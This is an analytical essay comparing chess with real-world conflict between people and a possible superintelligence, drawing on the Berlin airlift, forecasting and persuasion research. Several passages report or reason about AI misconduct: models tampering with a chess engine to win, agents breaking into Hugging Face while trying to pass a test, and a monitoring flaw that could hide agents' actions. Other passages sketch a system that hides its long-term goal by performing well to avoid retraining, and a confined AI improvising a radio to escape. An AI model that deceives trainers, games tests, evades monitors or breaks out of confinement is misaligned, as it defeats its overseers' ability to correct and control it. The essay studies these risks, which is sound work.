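In chess, a knight can blockade an enemy pawn by standing directly in front of it. A player can be sure the pawn won't move straight ahead because the rules list every move it can make. Soviet planners had no such list of the ways to supply a city when they blockaded West Berlin in 1948. The American commander in Germany proposed sending an armed convoy up the motorway, which might have started a war. His government preferred aircraft, although few people expected them to carry enough. The German air force had failed to supply an encircled army at Stalingrad in the winter of 1942–43. By the spring of 1949, aircraft were bringing about 8,000 tons a day into Berlin, well above the minimum of about 4,500 that Western planners had set.

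Everybody knew that aircraft could reach Berlin, but most people misjudged what an airlift could achieve. A chess player can make the same mistake, as Kasparov did when he rejected a winning pawn push against Anand. An engine could later check that push against every reply, but nobody could do that for the airlift.

Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, call problems of this sort "wicked" and give chess as an example of a "tame" problem. Nobody can describe a wicked problem definitively or prove that they have considered every solution.

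When two people play chess in a real room, each can affect the opponent and the surroundings as well as the board. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* gives Yudkowsky's list of what a player could do. The player could choose moves that suit the opponent's psychology, annoy the opponent or make them forget something. The player could also try to bribe the opponent with candy or a promise to let them win later games. Other options are to drug or shoot the opponent, switch pieces while nobody is looking, bribe the referees, or sabotage the cameras so that the opponent seems to have cheated. Most exotically, the player could make badly designed circuits work as a radio, reach a nearby wireless network and build a smarter agent on the internet. The player could also find an entirely different way to get whatever they hoped to gain by winning.

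Most of these tricks are easy to understand, but understanding them doesn't help someone who learns about them too late. The radio is different because it depends on facts the opponent may not know. The last item matters because open-world conflicts have no fixed winning condition. Historians still disagree about whether Stalin mainly wanted to force the Western powers out of Berlin or to stop them from founding a West German state. A defender who misjudges the other side's aim can win the visible contest and still lose what mattered.

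A longer list of moves favours whichever side is better at thinking of new ones, and that could be the machine. Arbital gives almost any superintelligence at least a one-in-three chance of being cognitively uncontainable, meaning that people could not foresee everything it might do. The exception is a system that can do little more than report which statements have proofs in standard set theory. The one-in-three figure is a judgment, and Arbital gives no derivation for it. Some connections between things are also useless to a strategist. A pebble thrown on Earth very slightly changes the gravitational pull on the moon, but according to Arbital, even an AI probably could not control anything that way.

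People can also shorten the list by giving a system no network connection and letting it answer only yes or no, which makes the contest more like a closed game. In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman suggest that AI tools could help people build many more systems with mathematical proofs of their security. But people may think they have closed off every option when they have missed one.

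### Rules without a referee

A chess server rejects illegal moves, but no court could have made the Soviet Union keep its agreement on air access to Berlin. The four occupying powers had agreed in writing in 1945 on three air corridors to the city. Soviet pilots harassed some flights, but the corridors stayed open, probably because shooting down unarmed transport planes could have started a war.

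Without a referee, a losing player may tamper with the game instead of playing on. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, told several language models to beat Stockfish and let them enter moves through a computer's command line. Morris (2025) reported in *Sore loser* that some of them tampered with the game. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 did this readily, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did it when prompted.

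The models played chess far worse than Stockfish, so breaking the rules helped the weaker side. A person losing to Stockfish could also tamper with the game, or unplug the computer. The researchers could easily explain what the models had done once they found out, and learning it late did no harm because they could stop any game and start another. The study does not test superintelligence, since these models could not even win at chess, and Palisade itself wrote "we are not there yet" about machines controlling the world's infrastructure.

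People can also refuse to play, which may be their greatest advantage over a machine. A chess player cannot pass, even when every move makes their position worse, and Browne used this to win his second game against Belle. But a company can refuse to give an AI system access to its bank account, and the people who run a system can switch it off.

Refusing can put people at a disadvantage, though, if their competitors accept. A company that gives up a very capable system may lose customers to one that uses it, and governments face the same pressure. After AI agents had behaved in unexpected ways on American government websites, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China (Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Rivalry can therefore put people in a position like Belle's, where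 they feel they have to move even if every move makes things worse.

A machine could also suffer from the lack of enforced rules. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) points out that commercial AI is helped by institutions that may be missing in war. For example, a program that predicts deliveries works well because suppliers label their goods honestly and keep their contracts. In a war, people have good reasons to falsify the labels. But a patient machine could avoid this problem by not starting anything that looks like a war. As long as people believe they are at peace, the banks, courts and power stations keep running, and the machine can use them too.

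### A contest that one side has not noticed

Chess players know when the game has begun and that their opponent wants checkmate. In Berlin, the Soviet authorities first said that "technical difficulties" had stopped the trains. Hardly anyone believed this, because all the routes closed so suddenly. If the routes had closed one at a time over several months, the Western powers might have spent much of that time discussing repairs.

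Hidden information can also help the defender. In July 1948 the United States moved B-29 bombers to Britain. B-29s had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, but the ones sent to Britain could not carry such weapons. The Soviet Union could see the bombers, but could not tell from their presence alone whether they could carry atomic bombs.

People in a conflict with an AI system can record everything it produces, examine the numbers inside its network and run it again from the same starting point. No chess player can inspect an opponent this way, and the system cannot do the same to a human brain. But nobody can read all of these records, and researchers still understand only part of what the numbers mean. Even with AlphaZero, which only plays board games, they could not explain most of the patterns in its later layers.

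A system might also hide its aims. A reader replying to *AI will change the world but won't take it over* asks what would happen if a system developed a long-term goal during training. Training changes a system that performs badly, so the system could protect its goal by performing well. Almost any long-term goal would then lead to the same good behaviour, so the trainers could learn little about the goal from that behaviour.

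Hiding has drawbacks, though. The system would have to do useful work for people the whole time and could hardly practise what it was planning. It would also risk discovery every month. If that risk were 3 per cent a month, the chance of staying hidden for two years would be $0.97^{24}$, or about 48 per cent. Waiting would still be worthwhile if people trusted the system with more money, computers and decisions each month, but not if they were getting better at detecting hidden aims faster than they were handing over control.

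### Forces that can change sides

Chess players start with equal material, but odds games show that enough extra material can make up for a large difference in skill. In a conflict with a machine, people would start with almost all the material, since they own the power stations, chip factories and data centres and command the armies. But a chess player has full control of the pieces, while people would have to recognise the conflict and agree to use what they have.

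Chess pieces never change sides either. In shogi, the Japanese form of chess, players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own. Money and computers are more like shogi pieces, because whoever takes them can use them. A system without a body could earn or steal money and pay people to act for it, and those people might not know who they were working for.

People also choose sides for themselves. The Soviet authorities offered food to West Berliners who registered for rations in the eastern sector. The great majority refused, and thousands of Berliners helped build a new airfield for the airlift. A machine that needed human helpers would have to persuade or deceive them, and some of them might change their minds or report it.

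In chess, one side's win is the other's loss, so two players determined to win have nothing to negotiate. During the Berlin blockade, both sides wanted to avoid a war. The Western powers responded to the blockade by cutting off trade with the Soviet-controlled part of Germany, and in May 1949 both sides agreed to lift their restrictions. Common interests could help people bargain with a machine or deter it. They could also help a strategist that offers some people a profitable deal at the expense of others, much as Diplodocus benefited when it played Germany in Diplomacy and French players left it alone.

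Barak and Edelman think it is misleading to describe such a conflict as humans against AI, because people would use AI too. They expect most useful systems to have short-term goals, such as writing a program that people can check when it is done. A machine with long-term plans would then face people who had many such systems working for them. Correspondence chess somewhat supports this view, since players with their own engines can usually draw against Stockfish.

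For this to work, the assistants must be on the human side and notice what the opponent is doing. They might share the opponent's blind spots. A second copy of KataGo would not have warned the first about the ring-shaped groups, because both would have misjudged them. This is already a practical concern. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) predicted that AI models would soon do most security work, including defending against other models.

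### Practice and second chances

After four hours of playing against itself, AlphaZero beat Stockfish by 28 wins to none in a 100-game match, as Communications of the ACM recounts. It could learn so quickly because a program can reproduce the rules of chess exactly, so its practice games were real games. Nobody can reproduce a city, its inhabitants and two rival governments as exactly. The Berlin airlift had a small rehearsal in April 1948, when the Soviet Union restricted military trains and American aircraft supplied the garrison for several days. That did not show whether aircraft could keep two million people fed and warm through a winter.

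Without exact rehearsal, machines lose the method that took them furthest ahead of people in games. Self-play also cannot supply missing facts. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that most tasks are not like chess. He says that people are limited by computation in chess but by knowledge in medical research. A machine could still rehearse parts of a conflict. If it had a copy of the software that protects a building, for example, it could attack the copy as many times as needed before attacking the real one.

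People can also practise against an AI system by running it thousands of times before they release it, much as KataGo's attackers practised against KataGo, while the system has no copy of human society to practise on. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in autumn 2026 OpenAI had teams of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found flaws that the company had not known about, and the company then fixed them. But a more capable system might find flaws that these agents missed, or behave differently if it recognised that it was in a test.

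A chess player who loses can play again. Rittel and Webber point out that a lost game rarely affects anything else, whereas every attempt to solve a wicked problem has consequences that nobody can fully undo. But the losers of most conflicts do get another chance. After its blockade of Berlin failed in 1949, the Soviet Union issued an ultimatum over the city in 1958, and East Germany built the Wall in 1961.

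If a defeat by a machine were permanent, people would have to avoid losing every time. Even a small risk per encounter would add up, just as a weak player's small chance of winning adds up over many games. But a machine might not get a second chance either. If it revealed a hostile plan too early, people could switch it off and train its successors differently.

That assumes people learn from the failures they survive. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI will change the world but won't take it over* instead expects each failure of an AI system to change only a few people's minds.

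### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of some of its agents when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were looking for answers that would help them pass the test, according to Fortune (2026), and OpenAI said they had no malicious intent. Neither company had agreed to this contest, and Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes OpenAI's officials as "caught unaware".

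Around the end of May, an OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on duty let the test continue. OpenAI later acknowledged, with "the benefit of hindsight", that some early signs could have led it to act sooner (Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)).

The explanation came about six weeks after the intrusion. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, which OpenAI had asked them to limit to the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026)). People therefore understood much of what the agents had done, but too late to help Hugging Face. The staff who saw the alert in June were like a player who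 sees an engine's quiet move and does not realise it matters.

The warnings may look clearer now than they did then, because anyone who reads about the alert of 27 June already knows what followed, just as a reader of an annotated chess game knows which moves to examine. To judge the staff fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. Their decision may also have been an ordinary mistake, the kind people make without a clever opponent.

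People could still stop the work. Immediately after the intrusion, OpenAI stopped using its most advanced models in research runs where they could execute code or reach the internet. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. After another research model gained limited internet access in September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, until 1 October. Condon reports that the company expects to have to "hit pause" again.

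These pauses were expensive, and OpenAI's new monitoring alone uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as what it monitors. The company could afford this, but it first paused activity only after the agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a switch protects people only if they use it in time. OpenAI now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting worrying activity. If the alert might concern a critical security boundary, staff get up to another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they are supposed to pause the activity. An agent taking one action per second could take 3,600 actions in that hour.

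The monitoring can also fail. The Straits Times reported that METR and Redwood found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the flaws affecting the safeguards it has in use, but they said they had not verified the fixes.

The intrusion shows that AI agents can do serious damage before the people responsible understand what is happening, but it does not test what a superintelligence could do. The agents were skilled at breaking into computers, but far from better than people at everything. According to the published accounts, they were trying to pass a test, not to defeat OpenAI or prevent it from switching them off. The people were not trying their hardest either, since staff had seen an alert and let the test continue. A superintelligence that expected people to try to switch it off would be much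 harder to stop, though people who knew they were facing one would probably not have let the test continue.

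## Does a more complex world favour the better strategist more, or less?

Most differences between a board game and an open-world conflict could help either the stronger or the weaker strategist, so listing them does not settle whether the stronger one's lead would grow outside games. Ted Sanders and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about this in 2023. The lead could grow even if people could still understand the winner's plans, and plans that baffle people do not necessarily work better.

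Sanders (2023), in *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?*, treated AlphaZero as a preview of superintelligence. (ANI stands for artificial narrow intelligence, a program that is good at one thing.) He would have bet his life savings that it could win 100 games before all the world's grandmasters, jointly choosing one move a day, won a single game. Yet AlphaZero rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and experts could give sensible reasons for most of its moves. It won by controlling the centre, protecting its king and attacking weaknesses more consistently than people do, rather than by finding a secret shortcut.

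Sanders also argued that AlphaZero could not overcome a large material disadvantage. He put its rating at about 3500 and estimated that playing without a queen would lower it to about 1500, so a grandmaster should beat it easily. The 1500 estimate was far too low for fast chess, since Leela without its queen now wins as often as it loses in blitz against players close to international-master strength. A player with enough extra material can still beat any engine.

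He expected the same pattern elsewhere. A superintelligence asked to design a fusion power plant would start from known ways of confining hot gas, run imperfect simulations and choose experiments to improve them. It might do this better than people but would still need the experiments.

### Modern Russia against the 11th century

Yudkowsky replied that weaker minds are at a greater disadvantage in more complicated and less well-known domains. No superintelligence could beat a short computer program at tic-tac-toe, because the program can play perfectly. At the other extreme, he wrote, 21st-century Russia could easily defeat the whole 11th-century world, even though the people on both sides belong to the same species. He placed chess between the two, but much closer to tic-tac-toe.

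Another commenter thought it at least as likely that the returns to extra intelligence diminish sooner in a complicated domain. They argued that the Russian example seems obvious only because Russia would bring its tanks, factories and supplies, and suggested imagining 200 people with modern knowledge and nothing else. These people might know how gunpowder works, but they would need time, materials and local help to make much use of it.

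This is a good objection to the example, but it doesn't refute Yudkowsky's general claim. Knowledge would still help those 200 people far more in the 11th century than at tic-tac-toe. The objection shows that an advantage in knowledge may take years to turn into power, and the other side can act in the meantime.

A third commenter proposed comparing tic-tac-toe, chess and Go. Perfect play at tic-tac-toe holds no surprises. AlphaZero changed human chess a little, while Go engines led professionals to adopt openings they had thought were bad. If this trend continued, in the open world machines would find even more that people had missed. But three games are weak evidence of a trend, and although the new Go openings are evidence of how much people had overlooked, they don't show that the winner's lead is larger in Go. Professionals also understood the openings well enough to copy them.

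Complexity doesn't always favour machines. People stayed ahead in Go for almost two decades after losing their lead in chess, because Go was too complex for the search methods of the time. Greater complexity can therefore change which side is the better strategist, as well as how large an advantage the better strategist has.

### More skill and more luck

A more complex world could widen the gap in skill but also make luck matter more. Suppose the stronger side's margin of victory follows a normal distribution whose mean $d$ is its lead in skill and whose standard deviation $\sigma$ is due to luck. The stronger side then wins with probability $\Phi(d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The table uses invented values.

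| Lead in skill ($d$) | Amount of luck ($\sigma$) | Stronger side wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 1 | 98% |
| 2 | 2 | 84% |
| 2 | 4 | 69% |

Yudkowsky's argument is about the lead in skill, and most of the arguments against him are about luck. The result depends on the ratio of the two, so each side could be right about its own part and still be wrong about the result. In Stratego, for example, the best program has a smaller rating lead over the best human than chess engines do, partly because good play involves so much gambling.

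Luck helps the weaker side less when the contest is repeated, as in a long match. If the two sides in the last row of the table met 16 times and only the total margin counted, the stronger side would win 98 per cent of the time, because the average lead grows 16-fold while the effect of luck grows only fourfold. A machine would benefit from this if it could make many small gains, but not if it had to stake everything on a single attempt.

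### When the rules are not all known

Yudkowsky calls a domain *rich*, relative to a given mind, if that mind can't search it well enough to find all the best strategies and doesn't know enough about how it works to rule out specific outcomes. Chess is far too large for people to search, but they know its rules and so can rule out many outcomes. For example, a bishop never reaches a square of the other colour, and a king and a single bishop can't checkmate a lone king. A player can be certain of these things even with no idea what Stockfish will do next.

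It is mostly safe to assume that chess and Go players could understand a winning plan, because they know all the rules. That assumption is less safe in the open world, where people often don't know all the rules. With strong cognitive uncontainability, a plan could look pointless even to someone who had read every step in advance.

Sanders answered that people already know many of the limits on what a machine can do. Any machine must obey the conservation of energy, and no heat engine can be more efficient than the laws of thermodynamics allow. He suspected that whatever energy system a superintelligence built, people would at least have considered something similar.

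But people can know the limits without knowing every method that respects them. Physicists in 1930 knew both of those laws, but they did not know about the neutron, which James Chadwick discovered in 1932, or nuclear fission, discovered in 1938. If someone had shown them the design of the first nuclear reactor, a large pile of graphite and uranium that ran in 1942, they could not have explained why it would release so much energy.

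The physicists of 1930 would have understood the explanation once they had seen the experiments. A machine would also have to learn the unknown fact. If that took new experiments, people might notice them, but the machine might instead find the fact in published results that nobody had put together. One of Sanders's readers thought that the real world must contain powerful methods that chess lacks, because living things are built from tiny molecular machines. Living things are evidence that such machines are possible, but they don't show how quickly anybody could design new ones.

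### Twelve bounces

Some things are unpredictable even to someone who knows all the rules. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, illustrates this with a simplified game of pinball. A ball moves without friction among three disks, and the player tries to keep it bouncing between them for as long as possible. Each disk has a radius $R$ of 2 centimetres, and the gap $L$ between any two disks is 5 centimetres.

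Imagine two balls on parallel paths, a tiny distance $\varepsilon$ apart. If a ball is heading for a point a distance $b$ from the line through the disk's centre, it hits the disk at an angle $\theta$ given by $b = R\sin\theta$. The second ball therefore hits at an angle that differs by about $\varepsilon/(R\cos\theta)$. A bounce doubles this difference, since the ball leaves at the same angle to the surface at which it arrived. By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, the distance between them is at least

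$$\frac{2L}{R\cos\theta}\,\varepsilon \;\ge\; \frac{2L}{R}\,\varepsilon = 5\varepsilon$$

The distance grows at least fivefold with every bounce, so twelve bounces multiply it by at least $5^{12}$, or about 244 million. If the balls started one atom's width apart, about $10^{-10}$ metres, they would then be at least 2.4 centimetres apart, more than the radius of a disk. One could hit a disk in the centre while the other missed it. Quantum physics prevents anyone from setting up the ball much more precisely than this, so no amount of intelligence can predict the game beyond about twelve bounces.

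The calculation also shows that more precise equipment helps only a little. A player who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre loses track of it by the fourth bounce, and one who is a million times more precise can follow it for only eight or nine more. This limits the better player's lead, but if the two competed to keep the ball in play, the one who could plan twelve bounces would still beat the one who could plan three.

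*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses chaos, the rapid growth of tiny differences, to argue against assuming that a superintelligence could vastly outperform people at everything. The argument is right about tasks that require long predictions of a chaotic system, but a strategist can often choose other tasks. AI Impacts, which published the paper, points out that professional pinball players catch the ball with the flippers and send it up ramps that return it to them. They score most of their points where the ball's path is predictable. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the paper made a similar point, that a capable system could design plans that don't depend on unpredictable events.

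It may also be possible to make a chaotic system predictable. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, a rod hanging from another rod, which normally swings wildly but can be held upright by shaking it at a high frequency. The post also points out that if chaos made planning impossible, people couldn't plan either. Nobody has shown that people have already found nearly all the order there is to find, which would also have to be true for chaos to stop a superintelligence from planning better than people do.

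Chaos makes one kind of incomprehensible plan less likely to work. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) discusses stories in which a confined AI starts a chain of events that no human could follow by saying something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice. Small errors would probably ruin such a plan long before it succeeded. Plans that tolerate errors tend to have fewer delicate steps, which makes them easier to understand. But a reliable device can still baffle people who don't know the science behind it, as an air conditioner would have in the 11th century.

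### Planning years ahead

Barak and Edelman argue that skill at processing information brings less advantage over longer periods. A sophisticated forecaster beats a simple rule of thumb by a wide margin in the short term, but both become less accurate further ahead, until the forecaster is no better than the rule. Barak and Edelman therefore think AI will have a much larger advantage over people in engineering, where others can judge a finished piece of work, than in running companies or countries.

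Barak and Edelman support this with the army entrance examination scores of Swedish men who later entered various professions. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, mayors 0.6 and doctors 1.2. If quick reasoning were the key to leadership, they say, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent.

The scores are weak evidence for their view. Medical schools select students partly by examination results, while voters and company boards look for other things, so the averages may reflect selection more than performance. In the same data, chief executives' scores rose with the size of their firms, from 0.4 standard deviations in the smallest group to 0.85 in the largest. Differences between people also can't show what would happen far outside the human range.

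Evidence from forecasting tournaments suggests that skill can help people predict further ahead. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) describes 2015 research by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues on *superforecasters*, the most accurate people in such tournaments. They predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. This doesn't contradict what Barak and Edelman say about periods of many years, but it shows that skill can keep helping quite far ahead.

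A strategist doesn't have to foresee the end of a plan. On move 10, Stockfish can't calculate how it will checkmate on move 60. It searches for a good move, waits for the reply and searches again, and its advantages add up. A machine could pursue a goal for years in the same way, revising its plan every week. Barak and Edelman could reply that people would have AI systems to help with the short-range work, so the machine would have no short-range advantage to accumulate.

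Barak and Edelman also consider whether people could understand a machine's strategy. They compare an AI adviser, which explains how each decision will raise revenue or market share, with an AI chief executive whose strategy has no short explanation. That strategy would be like a queen sacrifice that works only because there is an answer to every possible reply. They doubt such plans would be much use in an unpredictable world, and think sensible boards would not trust them. One reader objected that a machine would need only one such plan to succeed.

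If they are right, people will be able to understand most plans that work outside games. That would remove one danger, but people could still lose to plans they understand, as chess players already do.

### Are people already near the limit?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that games give a misleading idea of how far machines could surpass people. Computers win at chess because they calculate quickly, but few real tasks depend on speed. For those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, people build a specialised tool for the fast part and stay in charge of the rest. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore compare AI with people who use AI, and see no useful sense in which the machine is more intelligent than those people.

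Narayanan and Kapoor believe that in many areas the remaining mistakes are *irreducible error*, which no forecaster can avoid because it comes from randomness in the world. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

In forecasting, the accuracy of the best people doesn't reveal how close they are to the limit. Tournaments often use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event's true probability is $p$, even a forecaster who knows $p$ will on average score

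$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p)$$

Someone who always says 50 per cent gets a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* reports that professionals on the forecasting site Metaculus beat this by 0.13, which gives them a score of about 0.12. Only a better forecaster can show how much room for improvement is left. If every question were about an event with a true probability of 86 per cent, 0.12 would be the best possible score, but if most of the events were nearly certain to someone who knew enough, a much lower score would be possible.

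The computer scientist Daniel Reeves expects little improvement in forecasting. In a 2010 study he co-wrote, prediction markets, where people bet on future events, beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent for sports and 6 per cent for film takings. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that AI will forecast far better than the best people. He points out that sports leagues try to keep teams evenly matched, which makes their games unusually hard to predict. Human forecasting has also improved since 2010, so the best forecasters then had not reached the limit.

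### Machines catch up at forecasting

In July 2025, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) reported that leading language models seemed to beat the crowd on 464 Metaculus questions but did significantly worse than a group of expert forecasters. That November, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported that its system was statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on ForecastBench, a standard set of forecasting questions, though the paper called it a relatively easy test.

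The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reached a similar conclusion the following summer in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human results came from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI models had kept improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound.

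Live tournaments avoid this problem. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, people took the first two places and an AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. On 5 September an AI won the summer cup, and other AIs finished second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Each cup has only about fifty questions, so luck matters a lot. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* concludes that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions.

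This fits the prediction in *AI as Normal Technology* so far, because drawing level is not the same as doing meaningfully better. A critical response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, says the predictions about forecasting and persuasion have already been falsified or soon will be, but that is premature for forecasting. If the machines stop improving near the level of the best people, that will support the idea that some error is irreducible. Alexander expected a good indication within a year of July 2026.

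Comparisons with market prices suggest that any remaining room for better forecasting is hard to exploit. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined ForecastBench questions on which forecasters could see the prediction market price. None of the 527 forecasters, human or machine, clearly beat that price after allowing for the number of comparisons. However, one developer at Preseen, an AI forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months of betting, doubling the money almost sixteen times. He may have been unusually lucky among many bettors, but the case shows how much a modest edge could be worth if it can be used repeatedly.

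The machines' advantage seems to be how much they can read. The forecaster who writes Telling the Future works with Preseen, and he reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that an AI can do a week of his research in half an hour. For one question, Preseen's system interpreted Ethiopian election results published in Amharic. He doesn't think the system has better judgment than people, but it can look up evidence where a person would have to rely on judgment.

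People can also follow the machines' reasons. Alexander asked one system whether the number of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. It put the chance at 7 per cent. Its reasons were that more than 200 viruses cause colds, many people wouldn't bother with regular nasal sprays, and nobody measures colds accurately. A second system's estimate was 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster's was 5 to 10. A reader who understands the first system's reasons still couldn't arrive at 7 per cent rather than 15 without doing much of the same work.

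Forecasting is only part of strategy. A strategist needs to know what would happen if they took a particular action. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions. Experts there told Alexander that AI was probably still behind superforecasters on them. Nobody has good evidence yet about how well AI predicts events decades ahead, where Barak and Edelman expect skill to matter least.

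### Out-talking the debaters

Barak and Edelman also doubt that intelligence helps much with persuasion, since clever adults often fail to talk a child out of a toy. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this on adults. In their main experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers compared the change in their ratings with that of people who had chatted about a non-political topic.

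| Persuader | Average change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 14 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the policies themselves, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, see how far each of their conversations had changed someone's mind, and see what the AI would have written at any point. They then made 54 per cent more factual claims per conversation, but their improvement in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance.

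Speed explains most of the debaters' disadvantage against the AI. They took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did as well as the coached debaters. The total number of factual claims in a conversation was also a better predictor of its persuasiveness than the number of accurate claims.

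When both sides wrote at the same pace, the AI's arguments were no more persuasive than the debaters', which supports the view that people's arguments are near a limit in quality. But speed gave the AI a large lead in a task where, by the argument of *AI as Normal Technology*, it should not have mattered much. The people being persuaded could understand their partner's messages but were poor at telling when the claims in them were false.

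The study doesn't test whether AI can persuade people to act against their own interests. In its last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to a similar test with a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity willingly. The effects also faded. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After four and a half months, the researchers also detected no effect on a new donation.

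The participants were strangers who had agreed to a text conversation, so a trusted friend or a face-to-face speaker might do better than the debaters did. The researchers also stopped people from pasting in prepared text, which would have let them send more claims. A debater with an AI assistant could probably match the AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. It might then be as hard to tell what the debater contributed as it is with a correspondence chess player who uses Stockfish.
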